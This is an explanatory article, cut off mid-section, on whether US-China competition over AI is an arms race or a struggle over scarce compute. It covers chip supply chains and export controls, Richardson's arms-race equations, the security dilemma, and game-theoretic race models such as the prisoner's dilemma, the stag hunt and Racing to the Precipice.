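# Arms-race and compute-scarcity models of AI competition between states

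## What states compete over, and the terms of the debate

States compete to build, buy or control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the means of making them. The main competitors are the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the leading systems. Both governments regard AI as a source of military power and economic growth. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips used to train and run these systems, and China has invested large sums in making chips at home. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea also matter because their firms hold part of the chip industry, as do the Gulf monarchies because they offer money, land and electricity.

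People who study AI competition between states disagree about how to describe it. Many call it an arms race, some call it a struggle over scarce computing power, and some deny that there is a race at all. The description affects which policies people favor. Someone who sees an arms race looks for a way to win or end it, while someone who sees a shortage tries to secure chips and keep them from others.

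### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model drops off the frontier when better ones appear. Developers train a model with software that feeds it enormous quantities of text, code and images and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also takes computation.

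Training AI models and running them for users both need compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 graphics processors, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, at the end of 2025.

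Besides chips and electricity, a developer needs data to train on, skilled people to design the training and work out why it fails, and algorithms. Algorithms improve fast, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a faster reduction, about sixfold a year.

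Governments can withhold chips more easily than talent, methods or data. Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them, methods spread through papers and conversation, and data is easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and very few firms can make advanced ones. CNAS bases much of its case for chip policy on this difference. CSIS similarly describes the American controls as aimed at advanced AI and only secondarily at semiconductors.

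### The supply chain for AI chips

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the logic die through thousands of very short wires.

American companies dominate design, the first step in the chain, chiefly Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each has roughly a seventh of the performance on paper.

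Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to transfer a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes the two relevant kinds. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, can make 7-nanometre-class chips if the manufacturer prints each fine layer in several passes. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer, denser one.) Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which each have more than 100,000 components, print finer patterns in each pass. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has brought an EUV machine to market, and it also holds 98.7% of the immersion DUV market.

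China has no commercial EUV machines, because the Netherlands, under American pressure, has blocked their export since 2019. Chinese firms are trying to build both EUV and immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), that a Shanghai company had begun to produce immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. A Shanghai start-up has shown a prototype of the light source, one component of an EUV machine, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. A month before the DUV news, Low and colleagues advised forecasters to start from the mid-2030s for large-scale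 commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines and from the late 2030s for EUV. Five machines a year is far below large-scale use, so the July news does not overturn that forecast, though it is a reason to lean towards the earlier end.

The next step is fabrication, where Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the world's capacity at the advanced nodes. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older chips for cars and appliances, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). For the same quarter, Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, 5.4%. These shares include sales of older chips, so the near-tie between Samsung and SMIC is a poor guide to AI chipmaking. SMIC's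 best process is of the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC first reached in 2018. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres. It also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into one device.

Memory is currently the main constraint on the supply of AI chips. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron took 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and the shortage will probably last through 2027. China's CXMT has 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, according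 to *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But CXMT has only begun to make HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI regards HBM as the main limit on how many chips Huawei can produce.

The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. It names grid capacity, permits and political opposition as the constraints in the United States.

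No country controls the whole supply chain. The United States is strongest at the two ends, design and data centres, while Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms control most of the stages in between. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because a state with authority over them can cut others off. Much of Washington's power over the chain depends on its allies, as the Dutch decision on EUV shows.

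### Cutting a rival off, and the ways round

Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or services to named countries or buyers. A seller must apply for a licence, which the government may refuse. American rules also cover some goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. The United States and its allies have restricted exports of AI chips, HBM and chipmaking machines to China. These restrictions change over time. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the most powerful AI chip to win such approval. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025.

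Remote access means renting computing capacity in a data centre abroad without owning or importing its chips. Renting is common, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Export controls traditionally apply to objects that cross a border, so they are hard to apply to rented chips, which stay where they are. A Chinese company could train a model in a third country on chips that it could not lawfully import. This is one reason the Gulf matters to Washington. Under an agreement of May 2025, the United Arab Emirates is to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and who can rent those chips matters as much as where they are located.

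Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one a great many questions and trains on the answers. This takes far less compute than finding out how to produce such answers from scratch, and it requires access to the rival's product but not to its chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. CNAS notes that many observers believed DeepSeek had drawn on OpenAI's know-how, though it was unclear whether this happened through distillation or informal conversations. Distillation helps a developer come close to a stronger rival, but it stops helping once the developer has caught up, because there is no longer a stronger model to learn from.

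### When a head start grows

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which may speed up progress. Some people expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. For rivalry between states, what matters is its effect on a lead, and a toy equation makes the point. Let *A* stand for a country's AI capability and suppose it grows at the rate

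d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^φ

where *c* is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing capability helps further research. Now let two countries follow the same curve, one of them a year behind. If φ is below 1, the leader's proportional advantage dwindles towards nothing. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a fixed ratio. If φ is above 1, growth outruns any exponential and the ratio between leader and follower rises without limit. Nobody knows the true value, and real research would run short of something (chips for experiments, quite possibly) long before the curve went vertical. But a good deal of the quarrel over whether a few months' lead matters comes down to different guesses about φ.

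### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain is how much better off it becomes, while its relative gain is how much better it does than a rival. A state can gain in absolute terms and still lose ground to a rival. When Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese buyer, the American economy earns money and the Chinese buyer gets compute, so both countries gain in absolute terms. An official who cares about the gap between the two countries may still want to stop the sale.

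The political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote this down as a formula in 1988:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is the value a state places on a deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. Suppose a chip sale is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. If *k* is 0, the United States values the deal at 10 and approves it. If *k* is 2, the value falls to zero, and if *k* is above 2, the United States refuses the deal even though it would have made the country richer.

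For AI, *k* depends largely on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off a state is for reaching a given capability before its rival. A large *k* is sensible if being first by six months brings a lasting military edge, but it mostly wastes money if the second country gets nearly the same benefits half a year later.

### Where the competitors stand, and three views of what they are doing

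In December 2026, American developers lead in AI. The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. The gaps in hardware and revenue are much wider. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

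In the arms-race model, each government expands its AI effort because the other does. The model is based on the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another less safe. Its distinctive prediction is that a visible advance by one state should be followed by a faster build-up in the other, even where commercial demand gives no reason for one.

Those who treat compute as a scarce resource think the outcome depends on who has the chips. In July 2025, CNAS predicted that the capability gap between the United States and China should widen if technical trends held and export controls had a stronger effect. Because this prediction is about results, it could come true whether or not either government thinks of itself as racing.

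People who deny that there is a race say that the two countries want different things from AI, or that there is no finish line. Many of them emphasize diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy, where one country's progress need not harm the other. They predict that each government's spending and rules will follow its own domestic needs, and would look much the same if its rival made no progress. If American laboratories pulled further ahead and Beijing kept funding AI in factories and hospitals without rushing to match them, that would be evidence for this view and against an arms race.

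## The case that AI competition is an arms race

Scholars developed arms-race theory to explain build-ups of battleships and nuclear missiles in which each side reacts to the other. Politicians later applied the phrase to AI, often in a looser sense. An official who speaks of an AI race usually means only that the United States must stay ahead of China.

### How the phrase took hold

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision. They wrote that the key question was whether to "start a global AI arms race" or prevent one, and they wanted to prevent it. But by 2018 officials were citing the race as a reason to spend. Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called that year for more American investment in AI and said of a possible arms race that "we're not yet in it". Paul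 Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, recounts both episodes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

Foreign leaders helped popularize the phrase "arms race". Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in the same year China set itself the goal of global leadership by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes. In a 2019 American presidential debate, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) takes his remark as its starting point.

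For *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors. They counted phrases such as "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" as well as "arms race". They then sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or criticise the race frame itself. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense, and the foreigners who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments.

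*Contending Frames*, a larger follow-up by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), covered 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. The researchers found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of the competition frame, or about one for every 74 of those articles. This was the most common of the four frames they compared (the others were killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush), but more than 95% of the articles mentioning AI used none of the four. The count of 1,702 also overstates how often articles described competition between states, because the search caught any mention of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle" or "competition", including mentions in stories about ordinary business rivalry. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, had more uses of the frame than any other outlet, and the articles that used it mentioned Google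 more than any other organisation.

The counts stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Later evidence is thinner and mostly concerns who describes AI as a race. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words of speech and writing about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that industry speakers used race imagery very consistently, while academics and advocates had no consistent narrative. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise identifies technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest voices. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's thinking to a cluster of investors, foundations and research groups, including RAND and CSET itself. Many of these people stand to gain from the spending they call for, which is a reason to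 check their argument but doesn't make it wrong.

### The case in its holders' words

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body with 12 members, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves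 an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg defended the idea by arguing from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) notes that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the commission made a similar argument a year later, saying that whoever leads in quantum computing and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy.

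The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has the words "Winning the Race" on its cover. It opens with a statement by President Trump that competitors are racing to exploit AI and that the United States must therefore secure "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Parts of the plan have little to do with arms. Its third pillar is largely about competing for customers. It calls for the rest of the world to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, and the White House wants to turn that lead into a lasting alliance.

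Trump came closer to the theory in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Asked about this on 13 September, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and said of the opposition to AI and data centres that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The reasoning is that if one side slows down, the other gains. Chinese officials use similar language. That same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*,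 2026).

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, developed the standard mathematical model of an arms race in the 1930s. Let *x* be the arms of one state and *y* the arms of its rival. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* stands for fear. The more arms the rival has, the faster the first state builds, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* stands for the cost of the first state's own arsenal, which slows further building as the arsenal grows. The constant *g* covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's arsenal; Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind. The constants *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for the second state.

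Building stops when both rates are zero, which happens at

*x* = (*kh* + *bg*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

When both states react to each other, the balance is stable only if *ab* is larger than *kl*, meaning that the restraining effect of cost is stronger than the effect of fear. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, *g* = *h* = 2 and *k* = *l* = 0.3, the denominator is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, the numerator is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and both sides settle at 10. If *k* and *l* double to 0.6, the denominator becomes 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, and the build-up has no stable limit. If the unit of time is a year and both sides start from nothing, each then has about 34 units of arms after ten years and 128 after twenty.

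| *k* (first state's reaction) | *l* (second state's reaction) | First state settles at | Second state settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 31 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | no limit | no limit |

If neither state reacted to the other, each would still end up with 4 units, because *g* and *h* represent the states' own reasons to arm. Rivalry therefore accounts for 6 of each side's 10 units when *k* and *l* are 0.3. But two states that ignored each other would also reach 10 units each if *g* and *h* were 5 instead of 2, so the level of spending alone doesn't show whether there is a race. This matters a lot for AI because commercial demand belongs in *g* and is large. People who deny that there is an AI race are in effect setting *k* and *l* near zero.

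The model is crude. The states in it have no foresight and never bargain, and Richardson himself described the equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think. (Game theorists have since built models in which states do think ahead, and in which haste can cause a catastrophe.)

### The security dilemma

Richardson included fear in his equation but did not explain when it is strong or weak. The political scientist Robert Jervis took up that question in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), arguing that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack or to defend. The second is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

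| | Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Offensive and defensive arms look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier** | Most dangerous: a state can protect itself only in ways that threaten others | Aggression may pay, but an aggressor's purchases give warning |
| **Defence is easier** | A dilemma exists, but states can be safe without matching every move | Safest: a state can buy protection that threatens nobody |

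AI's military and civilian uses are hard to separate. A model that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair them and helps an attacker exploit them, and the chips in a data centre can serve a hospital one day and a military planner the next. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow set of uses, whereas AI's military and civilian uses are often identical, so an inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Chen's article illustrates the problem from the Chinese side. The minister cited the hacking abilities of two private American companies' products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model for cybersecurity, as evidence of danger.

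Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear, and it may differ between hacking, drones and nuclear forces. That uncertainty itself causes fear. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because rivals in a hurry skimp on safety and security. Brundage's argument seems stronger, because Kreps's depends on openness and states that fear each other have little reason to be open.

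### Spirals, deterrence and when arming is rational

The security dilemma can lead two states into an arms build-up that neither wanted. Jervis called this the spiral model. Each side knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that the rival knows it too, so it reads the rival's precautions as hostile. The usual example is Europe before 1914, and the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive and will advance wherever it meets weakness. The usual example is Germany in the 1930s, and the remedy is to arm and look resolute.

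Richardson's equations can express the difference between the spiral and deterrence models through the sign of *l*, which is positive when the rival answers arms with more arms and negative when it is deterred and arms less. With *l* at −0.3 and the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, the first state settles at about 4.7 and its rival at 1.2, whereas in a spiral both would reach 10. American officials who promise unchallenged dominance are betting on something like deterrence, in which China falls behind and accepts it. If China responds by building faster, the same policy only produces a larger build-up. The two models imply opposite policies toward the same rival, and choosing between them requires a judgement about the rival's motives that neither model provides.

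Charles Glaser, another political scientist, asks instead when a state that wants only security should arm, even though it expects its rival to respond. He argues that this depends on the state's power, the offence-defence balance and what the state knows of its rival's motives. In many historical arms races, the participants should not have armed, since they wasted money and soured relations for no lasting gain. But Glaser identifies three situations in which arming makes sense. The first is when attack has the advantage, so even a small inferiority is dangerous. The second is when a declining state faces a rising one and does better to build while it still can. The third is when new technology makes existing weapons obsolete and so wipes out the leader's advantage. Britain faced this after 1906, when its new battleship HMS Dreadnought outclassed every older ship in the world, including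 those in the Royal Navy's large fleet.

Americans who favour racing can argue from obsolescence, from decline, or from the advantage of attack over defence. Obsolescence is their strongest argument. The United States has the most to lose if automated hacking or cheap drone swarms devalue its aircraft carriers and satellites, so it cannot safely refrain from racing. The argument from decline is weaker, because the United States leads in AI and has a large advantage in compute. Nobody has shown that AI in general favours attack.

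### What would count as arms, and as a reaction

Anyone applying the model has to decide what *x* and *y* measure. In the naval race before the First World War, the measure was battleships, and in the Cold War it was warheads and missiles. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that a simple count showed who was ahead in those contests, though not who could use the weapons well. For AI, Lewis lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption as possible measures, but complains that with so many statistics, an artful selection can support any story.

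AI models are hard to count, partly for physical reasons. A developer can copy a trained model in minutes and run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas a battleship can only be in one port at a time. Laboratories also keep their strongest models private, and models quickly become outdated. Chips are easier to count, but a chip total measures a country's potential much more than its current military capability. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) concludes that Washington and Beijing both make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap.

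A reaction is even harder to identify than a stock of arms. To estimate *k*, a researcher would have to isolate the part of a build-up that commercial demand does not explain. Showing that both countries are building, or that officials in each mention the other, is not enough. Timing is also weak evidence, because commercial AI investment has grown so fast that an American increase follows almost any Chinese announcement, whether or not it is a response.

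### Scharre's objection and the 2027 budget request

Scharre denies that the competition is an arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and that its civilian uses may matter more to national power in the long run than its weapons. He then applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at the same time, caused by pressure from each other rather than by domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, annual growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20% or 25%.

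Scharre accepts that the United States and China are the kind of rivals that could have an arms race, but finds that the spending is far too low to count as one. An estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organisation makes the best use of the technology.

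Wallace's test concerns growth, and spending that makes up a small share of the budget can still grow quickly. But its small share limits how much AI spending could add to the budget's overall growth. To add five percentage points, AI spending, at 0.7% of the budget, would have had to rise about eightfold in a single year, which would have seemed absurd in 2020.

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested an increase on that scale for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and other autonomous systems with special-operations units. The group's budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase equals about 5% of the current defence budget, which is what Wallace considered normal growth for an entire military. The Pentagon's full request, $1.5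 trillion, is 42% above the current year's.

On paper, then, the American side of Wallace's test looks very different from how it looked to Scharre in 2021. There are several reasons to discount the figures:

- They are requests. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the autonomous-warfare money depends on a reconciliation bill, which Congress must pass separately from the regular defence budget.
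- Drones are not the same as AI. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said that the drone and counter-drone money was all going into existing systems and technologies, and the Pentagon lists AI and data infrastructure as a separate priority.
- Most of the growth lies elsewhere. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", alongside $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base and $47 billion for munitions. If every dollar of the technology line went to AI, it would still be only about 7% of the total request.

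Wallace also required abnormal growth on both sides. China announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025, which is above his normal range but below his threshold, and it does not publish a figure for military AI. Rapid growth from a small base also does not prove that a build-up is out of control. In Richardson's stable example, two states that start with no arms grow their arsenals by more than 10% a year until they reach about two-thirds of their final level. The new American budget does not overturn Scharre's conclusion about AI as a whole, but it greatly weakens the argument he based on low American spending.

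### Military AI and superintelligence as narrower races

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found general agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military applications. Scharre's own essay describes a possible military race, an "arms race in speed", using the phrase as biologists do for predators and prey that evolve against each other. If one military lets machines decide faster than people can, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both then have less control over a war, and neither has an advantage. Stock exchanges had a similar problem when high-speed trading caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded with automatic halts, but states have no regulator above them that could do the same.

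Rushing weapons into service adds to the risk. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The Osprey had no particular foreign competitor. Belief in a race could make such shortcuts more common, whether or not military spending meets the definition of an arms race.

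Holders of the Manhattan Project view reply that AGI's generality, on which Scharre's objection rests, is what makes it a military prize. If AGI means a system that outdoes people at every task, it will also outdo them at designing weapons, breaking into networks and planning campaigns. On this view, Pentagon budgets are also the wrong measure, because the work is going on in private laboratories. The largest American technology companies are spending roughly $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 12 times the request for the autonomous-warfare office. But they are spending it to win customers, so it doesn't meet Wallace's requirement that military rivalry be the cause, unless a government takes over the work or directs it, as the commission proposed.

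The reply also assumes a very large winner's advantage, which James Fearon disputes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To end the protection that nuclear weapons give, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys a rival's whole arsenal or a near-perfect defence against retaliation. No state could test either under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a state with a huge lead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a state can survive coming second, and racing is much less urgent.

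Karl Mueller, in the same volume, adds that governments act on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong. A state that expects its rival to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike could attack early to prevent this, even if such a strike would never have worked. In a milder precedent from the Cold War, many American politicians in the late 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own missile force partly in response.

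## Game models of a race between states

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models the foresight that Richardson's equations leave out. A game model specifies each state's options and how much it values each possible outcome (its payoffs). The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no state could do better by changing its own choice alone. If an agreement to pause is not an equilibrium, at least one side has a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it on the United States and China.

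### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose that two states must each decide whether to pause their most dangerous AI work or race ahead. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma:

| | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

State 1 does better by racing whatever State 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if State 2 pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if State 2 races. State 2 is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paused. Promises don't help, because each state would break its promise even if certain that the other would keep its own. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the popular argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, before disputing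 it.

In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each state prefers to pause if the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use these payoffs for a race to superintelligence:

| | State 2 pauses | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table prints the payoffs for a lone racer and a lone pauser the other way round, which doesn't fit their description of the game.)

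This game has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. An agreement to pause can last without an enforcer, but it can collapse if either state suspects the other will race. The payoffs determine how much trust the agreement needs. If State 1 thinks State 2 will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is therefore better for State 1 whenever *q* is above 1/9, even if it thinks State 2 will probably cheat.

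A state with proof that its rival has stopped will keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but will stop in a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is also an odd model of an arms race, because a state in that game races whatever its rival does. Its reaction to the rival (Richardson's *k*) is in effect zero. A build-up in which each side arms because the other does is closer to a trust dilemma in which neither side trusts the other to stop.

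### How rivalry produces a prisoner's dilemma

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's security as

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ

where *m*ᵢ is its own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and ψ (psi) is how much the rival's capability counts against it. If a state pauses alone, its own term stands still while its rival's grows, so it becomes less secure without having lost anything in absolute terms.

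Suppose that racing adds 4 units to a state's capability, but its expense and risk set the state back 1 unit. If ψ is 0, neither state minds the other's gains, and each gains 3 by racing. If ψ is 1, a state that races alone still gains 3, but the state that paused loses 4, and if both race, each ends up 1 unit worse off than if both had paused. A state gains 3 by racing at any value of ψ, so rivalry doesn't create the motive to race here. But once ψ exceeds 0.75, rivalry leaves both states worse off when both race than when both pause, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

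A shared danger can work against the rivalry. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, two states choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some risk reduction. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

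(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma (the report calls it a coordination game) if *c* is larger than the left-hand side. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left-hand side is 2, so a shared cost of 1 leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 gets them out of it. But no value of *c*, however large, rules out a race. Once the rival accelerates, both states pay *c* whatever the other one does, so the other may as well accelerate too.

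### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model from which most later ones descend. Their players are teams, which can be companies or countries, and the race has these steps:

1. Each team gets a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ (mu). If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, cutting corners does.
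2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

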